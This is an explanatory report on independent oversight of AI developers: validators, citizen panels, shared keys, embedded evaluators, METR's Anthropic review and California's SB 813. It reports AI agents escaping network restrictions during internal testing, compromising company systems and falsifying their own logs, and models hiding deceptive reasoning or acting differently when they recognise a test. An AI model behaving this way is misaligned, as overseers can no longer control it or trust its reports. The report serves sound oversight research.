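# Independent multi-party oversight of AI systems: validators, citizen panels and shared keys

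## What multi-party oversight of AI is

Multi-party oversight of AI means that several groups outside an AI developer share the work of checking it, so that no single company, official or circle of experts decides the outcome. The developer is the company or institution that trains an AI system and decides whether to release it. An oversight body is an outside organisation that examines, judges or can block the developer's decisions. Three groups can divide the work: outside organisations that test the system, citizens drawn by lot who judge what is acceptable, and key holders who must act together before a protected action can go ahead.

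Multi-party oversight responds to a conflict of interest, because a developer that tests its own AI system also decides what the results mean and gains from releasing it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, find that the leading developers largely control what gets tested, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are read. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticizes the same conflict in companies that race to release products and also judge their safety. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, give an example from aviation. The US regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

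In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA judged that companies' self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, partly because people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving. It also judged that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones, and noted that outside scrutiny may discourage a firm from examining itself candidly. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Someone outside the company therefore has to see material that the public cannot.

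Oversight of AI can cover how developers train a model, who holds its weights, and how it is released. In training, a developer runs the model on very large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Release means letting outsiders use it. A developer can offer the model as a service on its own machines and withdraw it later, or it can publish the weights, which nobody can then recall. Harm can also occur before release, when an oversight body that looked only at releases would have no occasion to intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and testing. The agents compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and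 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Control, and the tasks it contains

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control strictly. Identifiable people or institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action in time to change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act when they should have.

By this standard, a right to warn, audit or publish does not amount to control. The condition about time is just as demanding. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, so for two months they could make little use of what they had seen. The last condition, answering for inaction, concerns unused powers. The Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but it never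 used the strongest before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The definition covers institutional control, which is whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to stop a system. It does not cover technical control, which is whether anyone can actually monitor, constrain or shut down the system. Each kind of control is of little use without the other. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they concede that none of the governance theories they draw on establishes that their proposals would work. The definition does not depend on those proposals and can serve as a checklist for any arrangement presented as oversight.

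Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties now build, check and stop AI systems, with no structure to connect them. Checking consists of two jobs, examining and judging. Suppose testers find that a model gives usable help with a cyberattack in three attempts out of a hundred. Examining means establishing that rate. Judging means deciding whether it is tolerable, given what the model is good for and who would suffer from an attack. Stopping means preventing the release, and it requires stop authority, a recognised power to halt training, release or use, as distinct from a right to warn or publish.

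Kalkar and colleagues similarly describe the findings of outside verifiers as "evidence, not verdicts" and hold that verifiers should not decide which risks call for regulation. There are good reasons to separate the two roles. Skill in measuring a risk does not give someone special standing to say how much of it other people should bear. A group that both measures and judges can also adjust the passing standard to fit its result.

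A validator is an outside organisation that tests an AI system or audits its developer to find out what the system does, and reports its findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

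A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery (sortition), who hear evidence, deliberate and judge what risk is acceptable. The nearest precedent is the jury, and Rosenbacke and colleagues trace the underlying right to Magna Carta in 1215. There is also public support for relying on experts: in a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 56 percent of Americans would entrust the development of guardrails for AI to "independent subject matter experts". That question was about who should write the rules, though, and people who want experts to write them may still want a say in how much risk to accept.

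Key holders control whether a protected action, such as moving a model's weights out of a secure store, can physically proceed. Each has a key share, one part of a cryptographic key that is useless without enough of the others. A military precedent is the US Air Force's two-person rule, under which two officers turn two keys at the same moment, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. Key holders need to know which approvals the rules require and to refuse when one is missing, but they don't need their own opinion about the model. Their refusal does not affect any copy of the weights that already exists elsewhere.

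Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the jury and the two keys only as illustrations. Societies built such arrangements for things that moved more slowly than AI, stayed inside one country's borders, and had effects that people could mostly undo.

### Independence and capture

A "third-party" audit is not necessarily independent. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared thirteen kinds of audit in the United States, from children's products to nursing homes, and found that their arrangements differed widely. It concluded that audits are unlikely to produce accountability for algorithms unless someone also attends to the design of the institutions around them. An audit may function no differently from a self-audit when the audited company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little is done about the findings.

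Definitions of independence vary in breadth. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) defines it as the absence of conflicts of interest and treats resources, competence and access as separate matters, so an auditor can be independent and still lack the money or knowledge to do the job well. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) links impartial scrutiny to the absence of constraints on what assessors may investigate and how they describe their findings. For software that could kill astronauts, NASA requires a separate team with its own managers and budget, reasoning that one kind of separation is not enough. For AI oversight, it makes sense to distinguish four kinds of separation.

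Financial independence means that the overseer's income does not depend on the developer's goodwill. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists ways an overseer can lose it: regular contracts from a single company, shares in that company, or a later job there. Anthropic, for example, currently pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its first embedded evaluators, who are a validator's employees working inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

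An overseer has organisational independence if the developer cannot appoint it, dismiss it or choose its questions. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, helped its auditors frame the questions for what they called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues regard this as compromising the audit's independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes rating independence on a scale rather than as a yes or no. The lowest level is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same management, then by an outside firm paid by the audited company, and finally by an auditor that another party appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access.

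Even a public auditor with its own budget can lack informational independence, the ability to obtain evidence that the audited party has not selected or altered. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software firm for data about its own algorithm. Kalkar and colleagues report that when the state's Auditor General asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it credibly, completely and on time, and that later audits suffered. AI agents can also falsify evidence themselves, as the agents in the July 2026 incident did with their own activity logs.

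Intellectual independence is the ability to reach conclusions that the developer's own staff would not. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' workforce. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, warn that shared friendships and "similar schools of thought" could create a "monoculture". This kind of independence is probably the hardest of the four to secure. Disclosure and recusal can deal with a shareholding, but nobody has a comparable method for a shared outlook, and a rule barring everyone who had ever worked for a developer would also exclude much of the available expertise.

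Capture means that an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Weak independence makes capture more likely but does not prove it, and capture can happen without a bribe. Rosenbacke and colleagues say it could happen if exceptions in an access contract grow until they cover the parts that matter, or if someone drafts the conditions for a stop so that they never apply. Their test is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. This works well for money and appointments, but it would not detect an overseer who is secure in both and sees the world as the developer does.

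### Several parties and several independent parties

Adding overseers helps only so far as they fail on different occasions. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who write about AI programs that audit other AI programs, borrow a formula from survey statistics to show how far. If n auditors review the same system, and ρ measures how strongly their oversights coincide (0 for not at all, 1 for always), then the number of independent auditors they are worth is

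n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, three auditors count as 1.5 independent ones, nine count as 1.8, and no number counts as more than two. With ρ at 0.1, nine auditors count as five independent ones. Making auditors less alike can therefore help far more than adding auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as roughly two independent votes.

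The formula assumes that every pair of auditors is equally alike, and its measurements come from AI judges, so for human organisations it indicates only the direction of the effect, not its exact size. An older result suggests that the problem also affects people. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson studied twenty-seven programs written separately by different people to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the same cases tend to be hard for everyone.

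The parts of an oversight body must be independent of one another as well as of the developer. Three validators that are funded by the same developer and rely on the logs it provides are independent in name only. A strong reason to include a citizen panel is that its members have different interests and training. But if one validator provides all of the panel's technical briefings, the panel will inherit that validator's mistakes. Key holders who release their shares of the key whenever the paperwork is in order will not catch those mistakes either.

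### What exists in late 2026

Validators are the component with a basis in law. Illinois enacted a statute in July 2026 that requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, which followed in September, lets a public authority designate qualified validators as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but does not require developers to use them.

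Most multi-party oversight of AI today is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI announced its programme in November, with assessors from four organisations. Many safety researchers called the access much narrower than the company had promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, republished by Boise State Public Radio). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

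None of these voluntary programmes gives an outsider the authority to order a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, and that no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything. Citizen panels, meant to supply judgement, and divided keys, meant to supply a physical stop, are further from use. Juries have long been used in criminal justice and two-key rules in the military, but a citizen panel with a binding say over a developer and a divided key that controls what happens to a model's weights are still mainly proposals.

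## How independent validators examine an AI developer

There is no common standard yet for how validators work with the developers they examine. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for validators that a supervisory body, which need not be part of government, has designated as IVOs. Several of the bodies the procedure relies on do not exist yet, but it is useful for assessing what validators do today because it covers every stage of an examination.

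### One examination, from scope to publication

Before a developer sells a model to businesses as a programming assistant, a validator might have to find out whether the model would also give usable help with a cyberattack. The validator starts by setting what Kalkar and colleagues call the evaluation boundary, a description of exactly what the findings will cover. It specifies the version of the model, the software and data it works with, its permitted and excluded uses, the people who use it or are affected by it, the safeguards under review, and anything the validator leaves out. The findings hold only inside this boundary, so someone has to examine the model again if the developer updates it or a hospital adopts it for a different purpose. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so findings can quickly go out of date.

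Before testing begins, the validator records the question, the methods and the evidence it will need to reach a conclusion. It can change this plan later but has to document and justify each change. A validator that chose its tests after seeing some results could favour those that fitted its expectations, even without meaning to. For the same reason, the final report separates the results of planned tests from exploratory findings. Exploration is still useful because no plan can cover every fault, but an unexpected finding needs a second test before it is given the same weight as a planned result.

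The plan also covers what access the validator needs, and for how long. Some of the evidence shows how the developer built the model, such as training methods, test records and safeguards. The rest shows what happens when the model is used, such as operating logs and complaints, and the companies that adopted the model often hold it. Under the proposal, the body that designates validators checks that each request is proportionate to the question. The developer can object and offer a substitute, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision if they cannot agree. Today the developer usually decides what access to give, because access depends on its consent.

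Even with an arbitrator, validators may never receive some of the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, alongside pass and fail. Without it, a developer could withhold the records most likely to reveal a fault and still pass. The finding protects people only if whoever decides whether to release the system does not treat it as a pass.

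In the example, the validator would give the model many attack tasks, count how often its help was usable, and repeat the tasks with the safeguards switched off to see how much the result depends on them. Interviews with staff cover what tests and documents leave out, such as who reads a warning that arrives at the weekend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key Anthropic employees in a 2025 pilot review. Interviews work only if staff feel free to talk. CNBC (2026) reported that two former OpenAI employees said in October 2026 that they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes their account.

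In the report, the validator links each conclusion to its evidence, explains conflicting results and lists the conditions it did not test. For every serious fault, it also describes what evidence would show that the developer has fixed it, which leaves less room to argue later over what counts as a repair. The developer then corrects the fault or gives reasons for disagreeing. The validator retests each correction and checks that it has not caused new faults. A panel of validators who took no part in the original work gives an opinion on technical disputes, and any remaining disagreement stays visible in the record.

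Different readers get different versions of the results. The developer and the body that supervises validators receive the full report. A regulator or court also receives it when the developer has to take corrective action. An arbitrator or review panel sees the parts relevant to its dispute. A business that uses the model learns how the model performs in that business's setting, but not the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers receive anonymous results pooled across many examinations. The public gets those pooled results and a statement of the boundary, the overall result and its limitations.

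Kalkar and colleagues do not provide for a citizen panel. Under their access tiers, panel members would see only what the public sees, which is too little to judge a particular release. An oversight body with a citizen panel would have to add a tier for it.

### Three depths of access

In most outside testing so far, the validator has sent questions and tasks to a nearly finished model over the internet and studied the responses. This method suits questions about capability, because a model that completes a dangerous task is shown to be capable of it, whatever the developer claims. A failure proves less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time.

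Validators usually have little time to examine a model. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take legal mandates.

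A validator that sees only the finished model cannot tell how it came to behave as it does. Charnock, Williams and colleagues write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that signs of deceptive behaviour can appear midway through training and disappear by the end if the model learns to keep them out of its written reasoning. They also cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned the possibility of a test in 2 percent of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20 percent later. Remote queries also reveal little about how a developer uses its models internally, which is where the incidents of summer 2026 began.

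Internal documents and logs let a validator check whether a developer's public claims follow from its own evidence. They also record how safeguards performed against real problems rather than staged ones. However, the developer writes or selects most of this material, and an outsider cannot easily tell what is missing. Developers also have a legal reason to hold back, because a frank document may end up in a lawsuit once an outsider has it. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

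Embedded evaluators can compare documents, live systems and what staff tell them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems, and report that it found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that a remote test would have missed it. However, METR did not report any check of whether staff acted on the system's warnings.

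Validators can work on site and still have limited access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July 2026 incident, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They largely examined logs, including about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

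Charnock and colleagues favour keeping validators at the developer permanently, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a developer's internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. They also suggest that the validators' colleagues outside the developer periodically review the findings, because validators who share an office with the developer's staff for months may start to think like them and lose their intellectual independence.

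Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that embedding is an early sign of capture, because it makes evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal and narrows evaluation to the developers' own questions. An evaluator inside Anthropic learns little about what happens when a school or an employer uses the model. That is a good reason not to rely on embedded evaluators alone, but it is not a reason to avoid using them to examine what happens inside the developer, which nobody else can do.

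### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

A review that METR completed in April 2026 is a useful test of what documents and correspondence can achieve. Anthropic had published a Risk Report in February, including a section arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers only that section. METR chose five claims and rated the reasoning behind each, the information provided, and how far it agreed.

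Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from a staff survey, with details of how Anthropic followed up. METR also reused material from its previous review, which covered the same model's sabotage risk. This material included a version of the sabotage report with five passages that are not in the public one, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR received further information by correspondence during the new review but does not say how many questions it asked.

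Most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40 percent, so even a unanimous result would not have shown that the chance was very low.

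Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published summary had counted a missing answer as a no. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this. METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI that ran all the experiments while humans still chose the direction of research could speed up progress dangerously without full automation.

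METR received the supplement on 6 March and discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review, one covering the report as it stood and one covering the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. The second version omits two objections, one about the miscounted answer and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when it described the improvements. METR (2026) had also issued its sabotage review in two versions.

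This is a weak form of retest, because the second version gave Anthropic credit for corrections that the public report did not yet contain. Kalkar and colleagues would have the validator check the corrections after the developer made them. METR reduced the problem by recommending the original version to readers and promising to publish another review if the actual changes affected its opinions.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found that the report didn't provide enough evidence to show this. METR based its conclusion instead on its own measurements of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. Its verdict on the report resembles the "insufficient evidence" finding that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

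METR still had to take several things on trust. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, so although it had no reason to suspect strong pressure on them, it could not rule it out. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep other evidence, including internal test suites, out of the public report. It thought Anthropic was probably correct that automation would show up in AI research before other dangerous fields, but it lacked the expertise in areas such as biological weapons to investigate this closely.

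A nondisclosure agreement also allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information from the review, and because the process was still a pilot, the company could block publication of the whole review. It did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a matching pledge. CNBC observed that the pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and how they would report.

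Within a week, Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty was to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". The pledge's wording alone would let a company choose either a short review of its paperwork or months of testing by people who can see its internal systems.

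Negotiating the terms was harder. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The conflict is hard to avoid because the information a company values most can be what a validator needs to judge a risk. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

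The next day Anthropic published its terms. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share details when the stakes justify it. The six work apart from their METR colleagues, who cannot see their work even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

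Anthropic gave up the veto it had held in the spring. It can still require METR to redact information in narrow categories that the terms define in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the contents. Charnock and colleagues recommend something close to this, but they also want the evaluator to state whether a redaction matters to the conclusions, and the developer to give reasons whenever it refuses a request for access.

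Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's. METR was the only member of the top tier in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic had presented Accenture's staff as embedded evaluators a month earlier, but Reuters reports that Anthropic's partnerships with organizations other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

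A separate METR project soon showed that a developer without a veto can still withhold information. On 5 November METR published an analysis of Anthropic's pace of development, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

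Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers have to rely on METR's word that the hidden figures support its estimate. METR had partly addressed this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, by stating that, except where noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

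A developer might also keep the right to withdraw from an assessment before the evaluator publishes any findings. Charnock and colleagues mention such exit clauses as a way to make participation less risky. But a developer could withdraw whenever the findings were bad, which would bring back the veto in another form. At the least, the evaluator would need the right to announce that the developer had withdrawn.

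Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under their proposal, evaluators would go to a government body only later, as embedded assessments mature, and only if other mechanisms had failed. Until then, their warnings would stay within the developer's own governance.

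### How much assurance the tests can support

Better access does not help if the tests are poor. AI companies and the outside evaluators NPR interviewed agree that current methods fall well short of guaranteeing that an AI system will do what people want. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, who co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results have more sources of variation when a model is part of a larger system, and more still when several agents work together.

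Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. A good result can be misleading. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a model known as Hacker-Opus, although it showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

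Kalkar and colleagues add that a skilled evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still learn little if nobody has shown that the method measures what it is supposed to measure. US drug regulators expect data showing that a testing procedure suits its purpose. Nuclear regulators check computer predictions of how a reactor behaves in an accident against experimental results. Much of AI evaluation still lacks this kind of evidence, so a favourable report could give the public more confidence than is justified.

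Validators generally accept the criticism but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue some very long-term goal beyond it.

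Some of the problems also have partial remedies. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators study models during training and in everyday work, where there is no staged test for the model to recognise. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring validators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, and phasing in further duties as methods improve.

The validators' reply is more convincing for finding faults than for certifying that none exist. METR could notice that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and that the survey's lowest option was far too broad, without a validated measure of a model's intentions. A general assurance that a model is safe to release would need much stronger methods than anyone has now. For now, the people who judge acceptable risk will often have to decide on incomplete evidence. If they allow release when evidence is missing, weak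 science will make release more likely. Refusing release in those cases will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm.

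## Who licenses and supervises the validators

Most people who rely on a validator's report cannot repeat its tests, so they need some other reason to trust it. A two-layer design is meant to give them one. A public authority decides which private validators are qualified and supervises their work, and the validators examine the developers. Several US states put parts of this design into law in 2026. The main provisions in California and Illinois do not apply until 2028 or 2029, so there is almost no evidence of how they work in practice.

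### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that existing ways of regulating AI have one of two weaknesses. When legislators and officials write the rules themselves, they struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements as fast as AI changes, a problem Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit. Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to standards organisations, where industry has a strong influence. This creates a democratic deficit, because the details involve value choices, such as how much health risk to accept for a gain in efficiency, and the people who make them do not answer to voters.

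Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic want governments to set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Anthropic is one of the companies their proposal would regulate. A government might, for example, limit the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system approves. Companies and nonprofits would develop methods for keeping banks within the limit, and would have to show that the methods work to get a licence. Every bank would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would continue to audit the regulators' results.

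In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Hadfield and Clark explain that private regulators would not compete over how well they achieve the public goal, since all of them must meet the government's standard to keep their licences. They could compete instead on price and on better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark consider such technology essential and think the public sector is unlikely to build it. They also expect a private regulator to work in many countries under separate licences, so governments would not each have to develop their own methods.

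These private regulators would have more power than validators. They could set requirements for the companies they oversee and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which names Hadfield and Clark's paper among its main inspirations, also proposes that private bodies both write standards and audit against them. It predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more governance work, and proposes that several new organisations compete to find out how. The laws passed in 2026 adopted only parts of the idea.

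### How California's SB 813 changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. In March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan much closer to regulatory markets. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the dates and votes.

Under the March version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In return for submitting to them, developers could have defeated lawsuits over personal injury or property damage by showing that the product was certified when the harm occurred. This protection would not have covered intentional misconduct.

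The legal protection was contested because it would have left injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, points out that liability compensates people for harm and gives companies a reason to be careful. Immunity removes both the compensation and the reason for care. This general argument about negligence law would be weaker if certification reliably kept dangerous products off the market.

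The committee's analysis also gives reasons to doubt that certification would have been reliable. The bill required the Attorney General to consider whether applicants were independent of the AI industry but set no threshold for independence. Each certifying organisation would have audited its own independence, and the Attorney General could not have modified the organisation's risk management plan. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about liability rules, both opposed the bill.

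The protection was meant to give developers a reason to pay for a voluntary examination that would otherwise bring them no benefit. But developers could have chosen their certifier, and a lenient one would have given them the same protection as a strict one.

In May 2025 legislators weakened the protection so that courts would presume the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could try to prove otherwise. The bill then stalled in committee. When it returned in January 2026, it no longer included the protection. A proposed California AI Standards and Safety Commission had replaced the Attorney General, and the certifying organisations had become IVOs. In August legislators dropped the proposed commission and gave its task to the existing Government Operations Agency. The Assembly approved the bill by 67 votes to 6, the Senate accepted the changes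 with no votes against, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

The only legal protection left is a provision about evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can cite the audit, but the court still decides whether the developer is liable.

### What SB 813 requires

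The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect in January 2027. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop application requirements for validators seeking IVO status, criteria for judging them, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. This deadline does not cover the first designation, which could come later.

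Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, their proposed tests and methods, and enough documentation for the agency to check their claims. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it examines. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore have some influence over the standards for their own examiners, but including competitors makes it harder for one company to dominate.

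The procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take six kinds of problem into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the validator's integrity, objectivity or competence
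- lapses in cybersecurity.

The March 2025 version would also have let the Attorney General revoke a designation if the organisation's methods had become obsolete or if a product it had certified caused significant harm. The final law includes neither ground. The agency could perhaps treat the use of outdated methods as a failure to follow appropriate standards, but it will have to settle this in its procedures.

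Developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, release or operate an AI system in California, and the law gives IVOs no right of access to developers' systems or documents. IVOs will therefore need a developer's consent for each examination, as validators do today. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it examines, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The law adds a public judgement of which validators are competent, and a way to withdraw that judgement. IVOs must report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding or governance that affect their independence.

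### Registration, compulsory audits and a pilot

Newsom approved a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts certain AI audits in California must be registered with the Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. Registration is much less demanding than designation, because auditors mainly have to supply information about themselves and their procedures, which the agency publishes. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

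Registered auditors may not examine their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and their professional board investigates complaints against them.

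AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would probably fall outside it unless a state law required the test. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

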